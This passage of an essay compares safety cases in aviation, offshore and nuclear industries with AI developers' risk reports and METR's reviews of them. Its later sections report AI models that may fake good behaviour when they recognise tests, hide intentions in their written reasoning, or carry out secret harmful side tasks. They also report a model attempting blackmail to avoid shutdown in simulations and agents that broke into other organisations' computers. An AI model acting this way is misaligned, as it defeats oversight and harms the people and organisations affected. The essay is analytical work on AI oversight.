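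### Arguing for the answer you want

Haddon-Cave thought many military safety cases had a similar fault. Their writers argued that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the cases became self-fulfilling prophecies. He gave the same warning about Goal Structuring Notation, because engineers who start with "the system is safe" at the top of a diagram can be tempted to fill in whatever boxes will support it.

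Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticizes safety cases in general on the grounds that people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it does not require dishonesty.

An engineer who has to support the claim that a fire in the Nimrod's bay is under control will look for controls. When he finds a mention of fire protection, he writes it down and moves on. If his job is instead to work out how the bay could burn, he will look for fuel and for something hot. He is then more likely to ask where the fuel goes when a tank overflows, because he needs the answer to finish the job.

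The air force would not necessarily have been better off without a safety case. The Nimrod flew with the whole combination of faults for more than a decade before anybody had to write one, and nobody removed the danger in that time. A written case also gives people something to check. If it wrongly lists a fire extinguisher in a bay, anyone with a torch can find the error in a few minutes. But a false claim does harm if nobody tests it. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the supposed fire protection could have discouraged people from thinking further about the hazard.

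Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and told the nuclear industry that they were invaluable if used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers. Renaming them is easy and may help a little, but a manager who wants a particular answer can get it under either title. It is more useful to have someone look for evidence against each important claim and record what they looked for and what they found. "We searched ten years of incident reports for fuel entering this bay" is much better than "fuel is unlikely to enter this bay", because a reader can judge how good the search was.

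### Shorter cases, written at home

Haddon-Cave also wanted cases to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and accessible to the people who needed them. He thought some consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment.

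These are sensible recommendations, and most would have helped with the Nimrod. People might have read a 20-page case, and a mechanic from Kinloss would have found the figure for fuel leaks absurd. But a shorter case has to leave out details, and an outsider may need to ask for them to check it. That is manageable if the details exist and somebody can find them.

Bringing the work in-house helps less than it might seem to. The ministry's own team rated H73 tolerable. Insiders know how the equipment behaves, but they are also the people most likely to believe already that it is safe. A case needs both their knowledge and someone who does not share their confidence.

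In December 2009 the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). But the Military Aviation Authority later found that, all too often, a military aircraft's safety case was just a store of evidence with nothing linking it to the claim. Kelly had found the same fault years earlier in the safety cases he reviewed.

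### Whether reviewers catch bad arguments

Kelly listed a shortage of skilled critics among the common traps. He argued that companies know they need people who can write a safety case, but tend to forget that someone else must be able to find its faults. He also warned that a big, colourful diagram can make both its authors and its readers overconfident.

Lord Cullen found another weakness when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, about a decade after his work on Piper Alpha. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They asked whether the company was complying with its safety case but seldom whether the case was any good. Such an auditor could have passed the Nimrod case because it had a hazard list, ratings and signatures.

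Some reviewers have done much better than QinetiQ. HSE's questions about the first offshore cases led to better-protected escape routes and new mooring lines. ONR, the nuclear regulator, found gaps in the third Sizewell B review that EDF's internal checks had missed. This may be partly because HSE and ONR could stop an installation from running, whereas QinetiQ was only an adviser, but a few examples can't settle it. QinetiQ's failure was also more basic. Nobody there had read the document under review, so QinetiQ would have missed its flaws whatever authority it had.

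All of these examples show some of the flaws that reviewers caught, but they show the flaws that reviewers missed only if there was an accident or somebody looked again. One way to estimate how many flaws reviewers miss is to plant some in the safety case. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the reviewer seems to catch about 60 percent, so the case probably contained about 20 real flaws, of which about 8 remain.

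The estimate works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. It is easy to plant a wrong number or a missing test report, but much harder to plant a mistake that the reviewer already believes, such as the idea that an aircraft must be safe because it has flown for 30 years. Reviewers who saw only documents might also have noticed that the Nimrod case gave no evidence for the extinguisher in the dry bay, but they would have had to ask somebody who had been inside the aircraft to learn that there was no extinguisher.

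## The first full safety arguments for AI models

The independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft signed off its safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was much more thorough in 2025, when it did the first outside review of a full safety argument for an AI model. It read the developer's unredacted argument, asked follow-up questions and found that one of the answers was probably wrong.

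The developer was Anthropic and the model was Claude Opus 4, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. People and monitoring programs check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning would then look innocent whatever it was doing. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the argument and attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication.

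Researchers had been proposing such arguments for some time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power and proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic had published sketches of arguments it might use. Like the blank patterns that Palin and colleagues offered car makers, these sketches left out the evidence about a particular system, which is the hard part.

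### What Anthropic argued about Claude Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which introduced the finished document, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no earlier complete safety argument from a leading AI developer. They called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a preset level. Anthropic's policy would require such an argument only for more capable models, so this one was practice, and no decision depended on it.

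The report still has the parts of a safety case. Anthropic (2025) claims at the top that there is a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning that Opus 4 acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The claim excludes misuse by people and focuses on the model's use inside Anthropic and major governments, where it would have the most opportunity to do damage.

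Three general claims support the top one:

| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of working alone | Test results, basic errors in ordinary use, similar weaknesses in earlier models | Agreed, though a very expensive setup might make it reliable at some hour-long software tasks |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide what it is doing | Three tests of whether it could do harm or deliberately poor work without getting caught | Mostly agreed, but it might hide a simple motive |
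| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | An audit with well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction, plus monitoring in use | Mostly agreed, but it might recognise tests and behave differently in them |

In one of the three tests, researchers gave Opus 4 an innocent main task and a harmful side task to carry out secretly. With written reasoning switched on, the model kept mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. The audit also found that, in extreme simulated situations, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that it nearly always did so openly.

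The third claim depends on the second. A model with bad goals could pass an audit by recognising each test and behaving well in it. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to do this across hundreds of simulated situations without revealing it, and that a model so poor at concealment was unlikely to manage that. METR thought this step was weak because a plan to sabotage an experiment may be too complicated for the model to hide, while recognising a test could be almost a reflex that needs no written reasoning. If so, failing at complicated concealment is weak evidence about whether the model can fake good behaviour in a test.

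Anthropic then rated the obstacles to each of nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe as weak, moderate or strong. For example, a model trying to slant the advice reaching a government would have to act at nearly every opportunity across many conversations, which is unlikely without consistent goals. Leaking the company's secrets might take only one action. Anthropic judged leaks the least controlled of the nine, although it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct routes.

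The report gives no probability because its authors could not agree on one. Leaving it out is defensible after the trouble with Rasmussen's totals for reactors. But readers cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, so they cannot judge whether the risk is worth taking.

### What the authors admitted and what METR found

Anthropic was fairly open about the weaknesses. It was not highly confident that its tests had revealed the model's full ability to deceive. It expected that the audit had missed or misdescribed significant traits, and it considered most of its monitoring preliminary or incomplete. It did not claim that its list of nine routes to catastrophe was complete.

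METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Because Anthropic dealt with many of these, the published version lists only 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Two of the significant issues concern the hidden motives and recognised tests described above. The third is that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the data for future models. METR pointed out that existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were no precautions.

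METR also wanted the report to state more clearly which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would overturn the conclusion. METR's own check was limited because it had interviewed only one employee to test Anthropic's written answers and could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise had led them to revise their list of threats substantially and had supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning a better guide to what it was doing. These changes were modest compared with the shutdown valves and refuges that offshore operators paid for.

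### The later reports

Anthropic's next argument of this kind, the February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, relied less on the model's incompetence. The pilot's first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable, but in the new report limited reliability is only a supporting point under the third claim. According to METR (2026), the new first claim is that any model Anthropic trains with its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. This change was probably unavoidable as models improved, but it made the argument harder to check, because testers can observe a model failing at a task but can only infer its goals.

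METR was much less satisfied with another argument from that month, that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a regulator such as HSE would have withheld acceptance until the company supplied a better argument.

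In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later, Anthropic corrected some of the wording, and the report now makes clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system.

By August the document had grown to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and sets out eight claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. One claim is that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic had avoided making that claim in the pilot, as Rasmussen's team had avoided making it about reactor accidents. Now that the claim is stated, reviewers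 can at least challenge it.

The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A developer that overlooks its own early warning has less time to strengthen its safeguards, even if its models are still safe.

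### OpenAI's version

OpenAI turned to safety cases after an accident, as the oil and nuclear industries had, although its accident was far smaller. During a test in July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident in August, along with preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

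OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September. It proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models. These documents would come earlier than any of Anthropic's reports, which is closer to the textbook practice of writing the safety case alongside the design. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

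In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of how the company now works. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both posts describe a procedure without setting out the claims and evidence for one named model, so outsiders have no finished argument to check the way METR checked Anthropic's.

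### The same gaps as in the older industries

As at Scania, some of Anthropic's missing evidence existed but nobody had found it. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

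The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model a month later, without knowing about the incident. The Nimrod's safety case had also overlooked a relevant incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also lacked analyses showing how hard it would be for a model to poison training data. BP had to wait for better science on smoke in its refuges, but Anthropic did not have to wait and could probably have done more by studying its own precautions.

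The problem most familiar from earlier safety cases was missing reasoning. Like the car makers that Birch and colleagues described, Anthropic had plenty of test results, but METR's main complaints were about what those results proved.

Missing safeguards are harder to compare. The Magnox inspectors could identify a reactor with only one means of shutdown and demand a second. Anthropic admitted that its protection against leaks was relatively weak and its monitoring incomplete, but no modern standard specified how much monitoring was enough. HSE had the same difficulty judging whether gas detection was sufficient in 1995.

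### Why the comparison only goes so far

A reactor's safety case has to last ten years between reviews. Anthropic's pilot safety case would not cover a new model whose reasoning had improved by at least about three months of progress at the early-2025 rate. When it was published, it already excluded two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Listing the conditions that would invalidate the argument was good practice, and few of the older cases did it so clearly. But these conditions also mean that reviewers have to work quickly. METR assessed Mythos 5 in June (METR, 2026) and published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November (METR, 2026), with Mythos 5.1 in between. By comparison, the Office for Nuclear Regulation took about a year over one review of Sizewell B.

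Nobody writing a safety case for a new AI model can be sure what the model can do, whereas an engineer can usually say what pressure a steel vessel was built to hold. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

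AI companies also have little accident data. Offshore analysts could count gas leaks, but the few AI incidents so far have all been much less serious than the catastrophes in question. Running more tests helps only to a point, as Nuclear Electric found with its software, and it helps even less if the model behaves differently when tested.

In most places, a company can use or sell an AI model without a regulator accepting its safety argument. HSE could demand missing information and stop production, while METR can act only with the company's agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They worked from the report alone and expected better terms in future.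 In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, with procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. This should give the four organisations better access, but it doesn't let them stop a release.

### Whether the practice transfers

Supporters can point to what the reports have made public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of them, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot of information it could have kept to itself, "some of it rather alarming".

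Some doubts come from people who want AI safety cases to succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI. All three work at the University of York, where Kelly developed much of the older safety case practice.

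Another objection concerns who decides that a risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* rejects a comparison between AI and a mountain guide, because climbers choose to follow a guide, and instead likens the public to passengers on an aircraft. A company can honestly conclude that its model poses a low risk, but the people exposed to that risk have not agreed to it, and nobody with authority has accepted it for them.

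The doubters are right that these arguments support much weaker conclusions than a good reactor case does, especially about a model's goals, but they are less convincing when they argue for abandoning the practice. Anthropic corrected its account of the training after METR questioned it, and found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR to read. The company could easily have missed both errors if it had written its reports only for itself.
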